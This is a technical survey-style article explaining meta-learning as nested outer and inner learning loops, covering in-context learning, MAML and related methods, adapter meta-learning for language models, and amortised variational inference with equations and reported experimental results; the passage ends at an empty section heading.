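# Learning in the weights and adapting at inference: AI systems as two nested learning loops

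## Two nested loops: training and adaptation

Modern AI systems adapt on two timescales. Training, which can take months, adjusts a system's weights, the stored numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it responds to an input. Inference, the use of the finished system, takes seconds or hours. During inference the system fits its behaviour to what the user supplies, usually without changing its weights. Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is the branch of machine learning that studies one learning process nested inside another, and many researchers describe training and inference in its terms. On this view, training is a slow outer loop that produces a system good at adapting, and each use of the system is a fast inner loop in which it adapts.

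Suppose a prompt contains three product reviews, each marked positive or negative, in which someone has replaced the word "love" with "today". A fourth review, unmarked, reads "We today this kettle." If a language model marks it positive based on the first three, it has learned a rule that someone invented for that prompt.

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled version of this test in *ICL CIPHERS*. They scrambled part of a model's vocabulary of tokens (the words and word fragments it reads) with a random one-to-one substitution, so that "school" might always become "apple". In the control, they drew a new random replacement each time a word appeared, which removed the rule but left the language, the labels and the set of affected words unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, received 20 examples from Amazon reviews with 60% of the vocabulary scrambled. It classified 72.3%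 of new reviews correctly under the consistent substitution and 64.7% under the control. With 50 examples, it classified 82.6% and 72.5% correctly.

Earlier training had given the model its English, its sense of what a favourable review sounds like and its tendency to continue a pattern. These were enough for it to do better than chance even when the substitutions followed no rule. When they did follow a rule, the prompt supplied it, so the gap between the two conditions measures what the model gained from the rule. The gap was modest, mostly about two points or less on tests of sentence completion and pronoun resolution, and slightly negative in two cases. A model nearly nine times larger did no better on this measure. It is unclear whether the model worked out that "today" stands for "love" or only noticed that "today" tends to appear beside positive labels, though Fang and colleagues found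 weak signs of decoding inside the network. Either way, it learned the pattern from the prompt. *Rashid* (2026) uses a stricter design, a cipher on the characters of a whole language, which language models failed to undo even with step-by-step instructions.

### Terms and the general objective

Weights last from one request to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while it processes an input, and they normally disappear afterwards. The context is everything in the input that the model can use: instructions, examples, documents and the text it has written so far. A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is, and a gradient step is a small change to the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Ordinary training consists of very many gradient steps.

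*Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) loosely defines a task as a dataset together with a loss function. A task distribution is the population from which tasks come. In the cipher example, each substitution defines one task, and the distribution is the set of all possible substitutions, with the chance of drawing each.

Hospedales and colleagues write meta-learning as a bi-level optimisation, that is, an optimisation problem that contains another one. With the letters changed slightly, it reads:

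$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M} L_{\text{outer}}\big(\phi_i(\theta),\ \theta,\ D_i^{\text{test}}\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \phi_i(\theta)=\arg\min_{\phi}\ L_{\text{inner}}\big(\phi,\ \theta,\ D_i^{\text{train}}\big)$$

"Arg min" means the value that makes what follows as small as possible. The outer loop learns θ, which lasts across tasks and may be a full set of weights, a starting point for later learning, or a setting such as the size of each gradient step. There are M training tasks, numbered by i. For each task, the inner loop uses the examples in Dᵢ(train) to fit a temporary state, φᵢ. Dᵢ(test) holds further examples of the same task, kept back to check whether the adaptation worked. The inner loop reduces the loss L_inner, and the outer loop reduces the loss L_outer. The star marks the best θ.

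Scoring one candidate θ therefore requires running the inner loop on every task and testing the results. The inner loop cannot change θ, while the outer loop selects θ based on the results the inner loop produces with it. The two loops can also use different kinds of loss. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), the inner loss governs how the network stores associations from the text it is processing, and the outer loss scores the predictions the network makes using those associations.

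Few systems fit the formula literally. Inner loops rarely reach a true minimum, so *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses separate symbols for the ideal task-specific weights and the weights that a few steps of adaptation produce. Many systems also have no inner loss, which is a bigger difficulty. A language model runs no explicit optimiser when it reads a prompt, and Hospedales and colleagues concede that the bi-level picture is arguably accurate only for methods that run one.

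A more general form covers both sorts of system by replacing the inner minimisation with φᵢ = A(θ, cᵢ), where cᵢ is the context for task i and A is any procedure that turns weights and context into an adapted state. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar notation to describe classical statistics, meta-learning and prompting together. This form rules out very little, since almost any system that responds to its input fits it. It is informative only when one can say what A does and why the outer loop selected it.

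### What changes and what remains

The table applies the scheme to four common cases. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text.

| Case | Slow (outer loop) | Fast (inner loop) | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot fine-tuning | Pretraining | Gradient steps on a few labelled examples of one task | A changed copy of the weights, for as long as someone keeps it |
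| In-context learning | Pretraining | Activations that the model computes from examples or instructions | Nothing, once the context is gone |
| Generated reasoning | Pretraining, then usually further training that rewards correct answers | Intermediate text that the model writes and reads back | Nothing, unless someone saves the text |
| Test-time training | Training of the slow weights, often including starting values for the fast ones | Gradient steps on some weights, using the input or data derived from it | Usually nothing: the changed weights reset |

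Some systems do not fit into one row of the table. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) combines the last two rows. Its method uses gradient steps to write reasoning traces into a small set of adjustable weights instead of leaving them in the context, and an outer loop trains the model to benefit from this. Systems do not always fit the last column either. *Sensi* (2026) describes a game-playing agent whose weights never change, but which saves its findings to a database and adds them to its prompt at every turn. Its knowledge therefore lasts beyond any single context and can build up over hundreds of turns.

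*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes classifying a lasting change as training or inference by when the improvement becomes available. If the system improves while it is still in use, the change counts as inference. If a developer collects records of its use and feeds them to a separate training run, the change counts as training. A company that trains its next model on last month's conversations is therefore running the outer loop again.

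### New information and further computation

An inner loop can take in information that the weights do not hold, such as a cipher, a document or the result of an experiment. It can also compute further on information already in the weights and the prompt. These two processes have different limits.

A model that replies at once may get the prime factors of 8,633 wrong. Trying one divisor after another will find them, 89 and 97, without any new facts, because the number determines the answer. But more thinking won't produce the birthday of an obscure person whom the training data never mentioned, except by luck.

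Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, make this argument formally for what they call arbitrary facts, meaning facts that one cannot infer from the question. They treat extra reasoning as post-processing by a fixed model. Let A be the correct answer, θ the trained weights and Y the model's reply after any amount of reasoning. The prompt gives no clue to A, so Y can depend on A only through θ. A standard result, the data-processing inequality, then gives

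$$I(A;Y)\ \le\ I(A;\theta)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The reply cannot carry more information about the fact than the weights do.

Their experiments support this. They tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without search or other tools. One of OpenAI's models, o4-mini, wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at high effort, but its accuracy barely changed. Another, gpt-oss-20b, guessed more often when it reasoned more. It gave more wrong answers at higher effort on the SimpleQA benchmark, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort.

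The models date from 2025 and newer ones may well know more, but the inequality applies to whatever a model knows. It sets only an upper limit, and a quick answer can fall far below it. On FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining several facts, GPT-5 gained a few points when its effort rose from low to medium, and nothing more beyond that. This is roughly what we would expect if some of the relevant facts were in the weights and took work to combine.

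Whether the weights change is separate from whether the model gets new information. A web search brings in new information without changing any weights, while gradient steps on the model's own reasoning change the weights without adding outside information. Tools also differ in whether they add information. A calculator does further computation on numbers the model already had, while a search engine, a sensor or a user's correction can supply facts it lacked. The cipher task needs both new information and further computation, because the examples contain the rule and the model still has to extract it.

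### Where the idea came from

Two works from 1987 contain much of the idea of nested learning loops. One of them, Schmidhuber's Munich diploma thesis *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn* (1987), proposed that a system should learn its own methods of learning. The abstract treats every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it, and adds: "Of course we do not want to stop at the first meta-level!" The experiments were modest, and Schmidhuber acknowledged that the available computers were far too weak for the self-reference he had in mind.

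Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave every connection in a neural network two weights. A slow weight held long-term knowledge, a fast weight decayed towards zero, and the connection used their sum. They taught a network 100 random associations, then 5 new ones that disturbed the old. When they retrained it on some of the original 100, the rest recovered almost as well as the retrained ones in the early stages, even when the retrained part was only a tenth of the set. The fast weights had temporarily cancelled the damage, and as they decayed the newer knowledge would return. The network learned at two speeds but did not learn to learn, because both kinds of weight followed the same error signal and no outer objective trained the slow weights to make the fast ones useful. In 2016, Ba, Hinton and colleagues still argued, in *Using Fast Weights to Attend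 to the Recent Past*, that networks needed variables that change more slowly than activations but faster than ordinary weights.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to language models in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, a few examples of a task in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and let it continue the text with no gradient steps. They called this in-context learning and described it as the inner loop of meta-learning, carried out in the activations, with pretraining as the outer loop. Nobody had assembled a set of tasks for pretraining, but Brown and colleagues suggested that ordinary text already contains a broad mixture of them, sometimes with the same small task repeated within one passage.

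They meant their terms, including "learning", to stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task at inference or recognises one it met in training. The question is difficult partly because the answer can depend on which loop one looks at. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on how networks combine familiar parts into new wholes, points out that a problem can be new to the inner loop and familiar to the outer one. It adds that the inner learning procedure may have a different learning rate, update rule and biases from the procedure that trained the weights, so knowing that gradient descent built a model does not tell us how the model learns from a prompt.

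### Counting the levels

Authors place the two loops at different levels. In classic meta-learning, the inner loop is a whole training run on a whole dataset, and the outer loop needs a large collection of such datasets. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes that outer loop as "one level above" regular training. In the paper's own method, the outer loop is regular next-token training over many sequences, and the inner loop, one level below, trains a small model on the tokens of a single sequence.

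The difference matters in practice because millions of datasets are hard to collect, while collecting that many text sequences is routine. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) draws the same contrast with MAML, a well-known method for learning starting weights that adapt quickly.

Some authors swap the labels. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), for example, makes the pretrained model the inner loop and lets the examples in a prompt guide the outer one. There can also be more than two levels. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) reports that when GPT-3 was given a series of prediction tasks in one prompt, its in-context learning improved from earlier tasks to later ones.

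From here on, "outer loop" means the slow process that changes a model's lasting weights across many tasks, and "inner loop" means the fast process that fits its behaviour to one task or input, with or without changing weights. Pretraining and later training on a broad mixture of problems belong to the outer loop. Reading a prompt, reasoning at length and taking temporary gradient steps belong to the inner loop, as does fine-tuning a copy of a model for a single task, even if someone keeps the copy.

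## Training weights so that they adapt quickly

Most fine-tuning starts from weights that someone trained for another purpose and that happen to adapt well. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) trains the starting weights for the adaptation itself. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced it in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It is the plainest case of two nested loops, because both are explicit gradient descent. One round of training goes as follows:

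1. Draw a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
2. For each task, take a few examples, Dᵢ(train), and compute the gradient of the loss at the current starting weights θ.
3. Take one gradient step, or a few, to get temporary weights φᵢ for that task.
4. Measure the loss of φᵢ on fresh examples of the same task, Dᵢ(test).
5. Work out how that loss would change if θ changed, add this up over the tasks, and move θ in the direction that lowers the total. Throw the φᵢ away.

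With α and β for the inner and outer step sizes, steps 3 and 5 are

$$\phi_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta;D_i^{\text{train}}),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i(\phi_i;D_i^{\text{test}})$$

Step 5 is the unusual one. The loss depends on φᵢ but the update goes to θ, so the calculation has to pass back through the inner step. The chain rule gives, for each task,

$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\phi_i;D_i^{\text{test}})=(I-\alpha H_i)\,\nabla L_i(\phi_i;D_i^{\text{test}})$$

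The gradient on the right is the ordinary gradient, taken at φᵢ. I is the identity matrix, and Hᵢ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at θ. The Hessian describes how the inner gradient would change if θ changed slightly.

For a network with a billion weights, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, but the full matrix never has to be computed. The formula only uses its product with one vector, which takes an extra backward pass through the network. Memory is the harder constraint, because the software has to keep the intermediate results of the inner step until it has differentiated through them. Each further inner step adds more results to store.

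First-order MAML leaves out the αHᵢ term, so it computes the gradient at the adapted weights and applies it directly to θ. Finn and colleagues compared the two versions on MiniImagenet, a benchmark of small photographs on which the network must tell apart five classes it has never seen. With one example of each class, full MAML classified 48.7% of new images correctly and the first-order version 48.1%. With five examples, the scores were 63.1% and 63.2%. Ordinary training followed by fine-tuning reached 28.9% with one example and 49.8% with five. Leaving out the term made the network's computation about a third faster. Finn and colleagues suggested that it had little effect on accuracy because networks of this type are nearly linear over short distances, which would make the second derivatives small.

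Reptile, a later method, is simpler still. It takes several ordinary gradient steps on one task and then moves θ part of the way towards wherever they ended. (With a single step, this would just be joint training on all the tasks.)

An experiment with sine curves suggests why ordinary training gives a much worse starting point than MAML. The curves differed in height and phase, so the same input required conflicting outputs in different tasks. A network trained on all of them in the usual way overfitted when it got five points from a new curve. The MAML network fitted the curve, and when all the points lay in one half of the range, it could still fill in the other half. It also kept improving after the first gradient step, although it had been trained only to do well after one step. In tests with simulated running robots, ordinary pretraining was sometimes a worse start than random weights.

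### What preparation costs

An example with two tasks and a single weight θ shows the tradeoff MAML makes. Each task has the loss ½c(θ−a)², where a is the best value of θ for that task and c sets how steeply the loss rises around a. The first task has (c, a) = (1, 0) and the second has (4, 1). The inner step size is 0.2, and each task uses the same loss for adapting and testing.

Joint training minimises ½θ² + 2(θ−1)², which puts θ at 0.8, close to the steep task. Now let each task take its inner step. The distance from θ to a shrinks by the factor 1−0.2c, which is 0.8 for the first task and 0.2 for the second. The total loss after adaptation is therefore

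$$0.32\,\theta^2+0.08\,(\theta-1)^2$$

and its minimum is at θ = 0.2. One step repairs most of the error on the steep task from almost anywhere, so the best place to wait is near the shallow task, where a step achieves little. First-order MAML leaves out the factor 1−0.2c when it computes the outer gradient, and it settles halfway between the two tasks.

| Outer objective | θ | Total loss before adaptation | Total loss after one step |
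|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| First-order MAML | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.100 |
| Full MAML | 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.064 |

Training a weight to adapt quickly can therefore make it perform worse before it adapts. Without adaptation, the MAML weight has more than three times the loss of the jointly trained weight. The best starting weight also depends on the inner loop. With a step size of 0.25, one step would solve the steep task completely, so the best θ would be 0. With unlimited steps, every start would reach zero loss on both tasks, so the choice of start would not matter.

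An obvious remedy is to have the outer loop optimize performance both before and after adaptation. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) trains language models so that a gradient step on a text has the same effect as having that text in the prompt. Its outer objective includes the model's ordinary language-modelling loss before the step, which limits how far the unadapted model can deteriorate.

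### The same comparison in a frozen language model

In *LARC*, Zou and Donz (2026) compared the two kinds of outer objective on a real language model. They froze the model's roughly one billion weights and added an adjustable layer of 12,288 numbers at its input, the only part that either loop could change. Each task offered four short programs, one of them correct. An executor ran all four on four examples and returned their error rates, and the researchers updated the layer with two gradient steps on this feedback. The model then chose again without the feedback in its prompt, and they scored its choice on 20 new inputs.

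The static objective trained the layer's starting values to perform well before the two steps, while the adapted objective used first-order gradients to train them to perform well afterwards. Both used the same data and the same random starts. The score was the expected error, which is the average of the programs' error rates weighted by the probability the model gave each program.

On average, the results resemble those in the table above. Static training began at 53.95% error and ended at 29.30%, while adapted training began worse, at 61.26%, and ended better, at 24.61%. But each average covers only three training runs, and their results differed. Adapted training had a lower final error than static training in two runs, by 1.5 and 23.1 points, and a higher one in the third, by 10.5 points. Counting only the program that the model rated most likely, the final errors were nearly equal, at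 15.5% for static training and 16.0% for adapted.

I put more weight on how well the static version adapted, because nobody had trained it to. Its error fell by almost 25 points. The error did not fall when Zou and Donz shuffled the error rates among the four programs, so the static version was learning from the feedback. A more direct method, picking the program with the fewest errors on the four examples, gave 0.78% error.

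Adapting over a longer inner loop made predictions worse. After further training on the new task, the statically trained layer predicted the outcomes of 3,321 automated software-testing jobs, with the true results arriving late. Its prediction loss was 0.127 when it always used its trained starting values and 0.181 when it kept its updates as it went along. A mixture of simple predictors had a loss of 0.102. On the first batch of feedback from one of the two projects, the update increased the loss on that same batch in all three runs, so the problem there was more basic than a failure to generalise.

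### Does the fast loop only adjust the output?

Finn and colleagues described what MAML learns in two ways. The starting weights might contain internal features that suit many tasks, so that adapting means little more than changing how the last layer combines them. Or the weights might be at a point where small changes have large and useful effects throughout the network. The first description suggests that slow learning shapes the representations and fast learning adapts the predictions.

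Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested this by freezing layers during the inner loop and by comparing the network's internal representations before and after adaptation. The representations hardly changed, so the team proposed ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), which adapts only the last layer. It performed about as well as MAML on standard image benchmarks. *MAML and ANIL provably learn representations* (2022) points out that MAML's objective does not explicitly require shared features. The outer loop learns them because they make adaptation in the inner loop easy.

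Wang, Yip and Li (2024), in *Dynamics of meta-learning representation in the teacher-student scenario*, worked out how this can happen in a two-layer network. All their tasks share the same first layer and differ only in their output weights, which are random and centred on zero. A single network without an inner loop could learn nothing from these tasks, because their outputs average to zero for every input. First-order ANIL can recover the shared layer. With three hidden units and an inner step size of 9, each of the learner's units eventually matched a different unit of the true layer, and the error on new tasks fell almost to zero. With a step size of 3, all three of the learner's units matched the same true unit, and the error stayed on a plateau for the rest of the analysis. So even when the tasks are built with a shared layer, whether the outer loop finds it depends on the inner step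 size.

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) introduced CAVIA in *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning*. CAVIA gives the network a few extra inputs, called context parameters, which start at zero for every task. The inner loop changes only these parameters, while the outer loop trains all the other weights, differentiating through the inner step as MAML does.

On the sine curves, the mean squared error was 0.84 with one context parameter, 0.21 with two, and 0.19 with four or more. The curves vary only in height and phase, so one would expect a description of the task to need about two numbers. MAML, which changed the whole network, had an error of 0.33, or 0.23 at best with extra inputs.

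CAVIA supports the idea that fast learning can be limited to a few parameters, but not that it belongs at the output. In this network, the context parameters enter at the first layer and alter everything computed after it, so adapting them changes the representation of each input while the weights stay fixed.

Another weakness of the evidence for feature reuse is that it comes from benchmarks with very similar training and test tasks. Zintgraf and colleagues noted that some common benchmarks need little adaptation. If the features that separate dogs from lorries also separate cats from buses, a network that reuses them will do well, and the result will reflect the benchmark as much as MAML. Methods of this family do worse when the training and test tasks come from different datasets, according to *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025).

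*Meta-ticket* (2022) describes BOIL, a variant of MAML that does the opposite of ANIL by freezing the last layer during the inner loop, which forces the features to change. BOIL beat both MAML and ANIL on tasks from a different domain. Adjusting the output is enough when the slow loop has already built the right features, but a new domain may need features it has not built.

Even within one domain, the slow loop may learn where a gradient step will lead, as well as learning features. In *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) used MAML to prepare small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to produce sequences that alternate two numbers, such as "5 42 5 42". Each pair of numbers was a separate task. After one gradient step on 100 examples, the networks matched the intended sequences perfectly, scoring 1.00.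 Networks with random starting weights scored 0.062 after five steps. Networks given ordinary training on the same data for the same number of steps stayed below 0.1 after rapid adaptation.

Tenenbaum and McCoy then did arithmetic on whole sets of adapted weights. They took the weights for the pair (1, 5), added those for (2, 6) and subtracted those for (2, 5). The resulting network produced the pair (1, 6), a task on which it had taken no gradient step. Over 100 such sums the score was again 1.00. It was lower on some harder families of sequences, for example 0.79 for transformers when the tasks depended on odd and even counts. The sums failed almost completely when the weights came from different MAML starting points, so each run of the outer loop seems to organize the weight space around its own starting point.

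The arithmetic generally worked less well in networks that started from random or ordinarily pretrained weights, even after they had trained long enough to master each task. This links the orderly layout to training for fast adaptation, but doesn't prove that the layout causes the fast adaptation. The simplest tasks could also involve feature reuse, where the starting weights already contain the alternating pattern and the gradient step only fills in the two numbers.

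### Starting values for language-model adapters

Full MAML takes a lot of computation and memory for a large language model. It needs second-order gradients and has to store an adapted copy of the weights for every task, as Zhang, Snell and Griffiths (2025) explain in *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models*. Most recent work therefore meta-learns only an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has about 65,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

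*MeTA-LoRA* (2025) applies MAML almost unchanged to a shared adapter. For each task, it trains a separate copy of the adapter on a few examples, then updates the shared adapter with gradients from further examples of all the tasks together. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* meta-learns initial weights for a different inner loop, in which the model updates its weights as it reads.

ABMLL, a method from Zhang and colleagues, avoids the separate copies. It treats each task's weights as a random draw from a distribution around the shared weights. All tasks use the same components to estimate this distribution, so memory use does not grow with the number of tasks. Peak memory was 7.6% higher than for plain LoRA. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 34 classification tasks, then adapted it to each of 15 others with five gradient steps. Accuracy was 75.2% with ABMLL, 73.0% with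 Reptile and 71.6% with plain LoRA.

Most of the gain on this test may have come from the order of the data. A control that used plain LoRA with no shared distribution, but trained on one task at a time for five steps as the meta-learning methods do, scored 74.5%. The meta-learning itself does seem to have helped on tasks of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. There the same control scored 75.5%, below plain LoRA's 78.5%, while ABMLL reached 82.2% and Reptile 83.3%. When the prompt contained worked examples, ABMLL still improved accuracy on the 15 classification tasks, scoring 77.4% against 71.0% for a model trained only to use such examples.

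Vetcha, Xu and Liu (2026) argue in *Decoupling Generalization and Adaptation in Meta-Learning for Large Language Models* that one set of starting weights should not have to both perform well in general and adapt easily. In their system, a separate network produces adapter weights from a new task's examples, and a reinforcement-learning procedure then refines them according to measured performance. Using a model with 1.5 billion weights, the system averaged 67.7% on benchmarks close to its training tasks, compared with 65.5% for a version of MAML for language models. On more distant benchmarks, the averages were 47.5% and 42.3%. These gains can't be attributed to the separation alone, because the new system also adapts by a different and more flexible procedure.

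The untouched model averaged 42.9% on the distant benchmarks, slightly above the MAML version and well above ABMLL, which averaged 34.3%. On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the untouched model solved 51.8%. With the generated adapter it solved 32.6%, and refinement raised this to 51.4%.

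## Amortised inference: paying for inference during training

MAML shortens the optimisation that each new task needs. Amortised inference removes it by training a network to output directly an answer that would otherwise need a separate computation for every query. The idea comes from probabilistic modelling, where "inference" has the older, narrower meaning of working out hidden causes from an observation.

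Call the hidden causes z and the observation x. For a handwritten digit, z might describe its shape, slant and stroke width, and x is the pixels. The model supplies a prior p(z), the probability of each hidden state before anyone looks, and a likelihood p(x|z), the probability of the observation given that state. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each hidden state given the observation:

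$$p(z\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid z)\,p(z)}{p(x)},\qquad p(x)=\sum_z p(x\mid z)\,p(z)$$

The sum takes the most computation. With 50 yes-or-no hidden variables, it has 2⁵⁰ terms, about 10¹⁵, and it must be recomputed for every new image.

Variational inference replaces the sum with an optimisation. One chooses a family of simple distributions q(z;λ), often Gaussians whose means and variances make up λ, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. It relies on the identity

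$$\log p(x)=\mathcal{L}(\lambda)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z;\lambda)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the posterior and is never negative. The other term, L(λ), is the average of log p(x,z) − log q(z;λ) over samples from q, and we can estimate it without knowing the posterior. The left side does not depend on λ, so gradient steps that raise L(λ) bring q closer to the posterior. These steps form an inner loop that starts from scratch for each observation.

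An encoder replaces this loop with a single pass through a network, λ = e(x;ψ). Training adjusts the encoder's weights ψ to raise the average L over a dataset. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the same training also fits a decoder, the network that turns z back into x.

*Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) described the general strategy as doing computation up front so that a wide range of later queries would be fast. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) argued that people do something similar. Most inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question a second time takes as much work as the first. But a person who has found the dalmatian in a blotchy black-and-white picture sees it immediately the next time.

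In Gershman and Goodman's first experiment, 146 people judged which officers in a military hierarchy had probably defected. Each person's answer to an easy question partly predicted their later answer to a harder question that contained it (a correlation of 0.28). There was no significant correlation when the harder question came first. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster if they had answered the easy one first. Gershman and Goodman proposed a cache as the mechanism, which stores finished pieces of inference and reuses them. An encoder, by contrast, stores no answers and can respond to observations it has not received before, though its responses can be wrong.

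### The break-even point

Suppose training the network costs T, each of its answers costs a, and a separate optimisation costs s. For N queries, amortising costs T + Na and optimising each time costs Ns. The two are equal at

$$N=\frac{T}{s-a}$$

If training takes T = 10²¹ FLOP (floating-point operations), the trained network uses a = 10¹⁰ per query, and optimising each query separately uses s = 10¹³, amortising uses less total compute after about 10⁸ queries. It uses about a hundred times more compute than separate optimisation at a million queries, and about ninety times less at ten billion. Reducing a would hardly change the break-even point, because a is already a thousandth of s. The calculation assumes that both methods give equally good answers and that the queries resemble those in the network's training data.

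Psychologists fit mathematical models of decision-making to people's choices and response times. Amortised inference usually needs a separate network for each model, so every revision of a model means training again. In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained one network, CogFormerV2, to cover 14.6 billion model configurations, which took about a day on a single GPU. They estimate that training separate networks for all of them would take 36.5 billion hours, which is about 2.5 hours each. Nobody would fit that many models, but at that rate the shared network saves training time for anyone who needs more than about ten configurations.

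The shared network was slightly less accurate than networks trained on a single configuration. On one family of models, its typical error in recovering parameters was 0.054, compared with 0.046 for the specialised networks, and the differences on two other families were similarly small. The gap was wider on a family outside its original training. After further training on 12.8 million simulations from that family, its error was 0.134, compared with 0.076 for the specialised networks. Queries that the original training did not cover therefore shouldn't count towards the break-even total.

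### The amortisation gap

An encoder's approximate posterior can be inaccurate for two reasons. If the true posterior has two peaks and the encoder can output only Gaussians, which have a single peak, even the best Gaussian will be wrong. This error from the restricted family is called the approximation gap. If the encoder also outputs a worse Gaussian than the best one available, the extra error is called the amortisation gap.

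Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated the two. With λ* for the best settings for one observation and λ̂ for the encoder's output,

$$\log p(x)-\mathcal{L}(\hat\lambda)=\underbrace{\log p(x)-\mathcal{L}(\lambda^{*})}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathcal{L}(\lambda^{*})-\mathcal{L}(\hat\lambda)}_{\text{amortisation gap}}$$

They estimated λ* by running a long optimisation for each image, and log p(x) by expensive sampling. The results below are for Gaussian families on training images, in nats. (One nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.)

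| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified colours | 14.75 | 37.47 |

On the harder images, most of the error came from the encoder. This is partly because the decoder trains alongside the encoder and learns to produce posteriors that fit the chosen family, which reduces the approximation gap.

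*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) suggests a richer family to reduce the approximation gap and better optimisation of λ for each data point to reduce the amortisation gap. In practice the remedies overlap. Cremer and colleagues kept one decoder fixed and trained new, very simple encoders for it. Changing from Gaussians to a more flexible family reduced the approximation gap from 1.91 to 0.78 nats, but it also reduced the amortisation gap from 43.22 to 13.10 nats. The flexible family came with extra network layers, which also helped the encoder. Some of the improvements that researchers credit to richer families may therefore come from better encoders.

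A larger encoder also narrows the gap on the training data, from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST, but it overfitted and did worse on new images than a standard encoder with a flexible family. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends limiting the encoder's capacity to keep both the encoder and the decoder from overfitting. Optimising afresh for each query leaves no encoder to overfit, though the decoder still can.

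### Refining the network's answer

Semi-amortised inference uses both methods, taking the encoder's output as a starting point and improving it for the query at hand. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, trained the whole procedure together:

1. The encoder reads x and outputs a first answer, λ₀.
2. A fixed number of gradient steps on L improve it, giving λ₁, λ₂ and so on.
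3. Training scores only the final answer and differentiates back through the steps to update the encoder and the decoder.

For a single step of size α, the gradient that reaches the encoder is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\lambda_0}=(I+\alpha H)\,\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\lambda_1}$$

where H is the Hessian of L at λ₀. This is MAML's correction with the sign reversed, because the steps go uphill. MAML learns one starting point for all tasks, while the encoder computes a different one for each observation.

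In an experiment with artificial sequences, Kim and colleagues fixed the decoder to the true process that had generated the data, so any excess loss came from inference. The lowest achievable loss was about 19.63. The encoder alone had a loss of 21.77, and 20 gradient steps from a random start gave 22.33. Combining the two methods gave 20.13, which removed about three-quarters of the encoder's excess loss.

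The gains were smaller on questions and answers from Yahoo. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, was 62.5 for an ordinary VAE, 61.6 for a language model with no hidden variables, and 60.4 for the semi-amortised model with 20 refinement steps. Refinement at test time lowered the semi-amortised model's perplexity by 1.6 points, from 62.0, while 40 steps of test-time optimisation lowered the ordinary VAE's by only about 0.4. As with MAML, the inner loop helped more when the outer loop had trained the model for it. Using more steps at test time than in training brought no improvement.

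This preparation can also go wrong as it did for MAML. When Kim and colleagues did not limit the size of the gradients, the model came to rely too heavily on refinement, and the encoder's first answers were poor.

Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, trained the refinement rule too. Their network takes the current λ and the gradient of L and outputs the next λ. This learned optimiser replaces a hand-written update rule such as gradient descent. Under some simplifying assumptions, an ordinary encoder is the special case with one step. The learned optimiser reduced perplexity from 323 to 285 on word counts from news articles, but improved the fit on MNIST by only 0.3 nats. It was trained with 16 steps, and its answers stayed stable over hundreds of steps.

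Refinement has to run for every query. In the earlier example, if it takes 10¹² FLOP per query, a tenth of a full optimisation, the break-even point rises only from about 100 million queries to 111 million. But at ten billion queries, the total compute is about ten times what it would be with the encoder alone. A service with that many queries would have to decide whether the smaller gap was worth the extra compute.

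### From single observations to whole datasets

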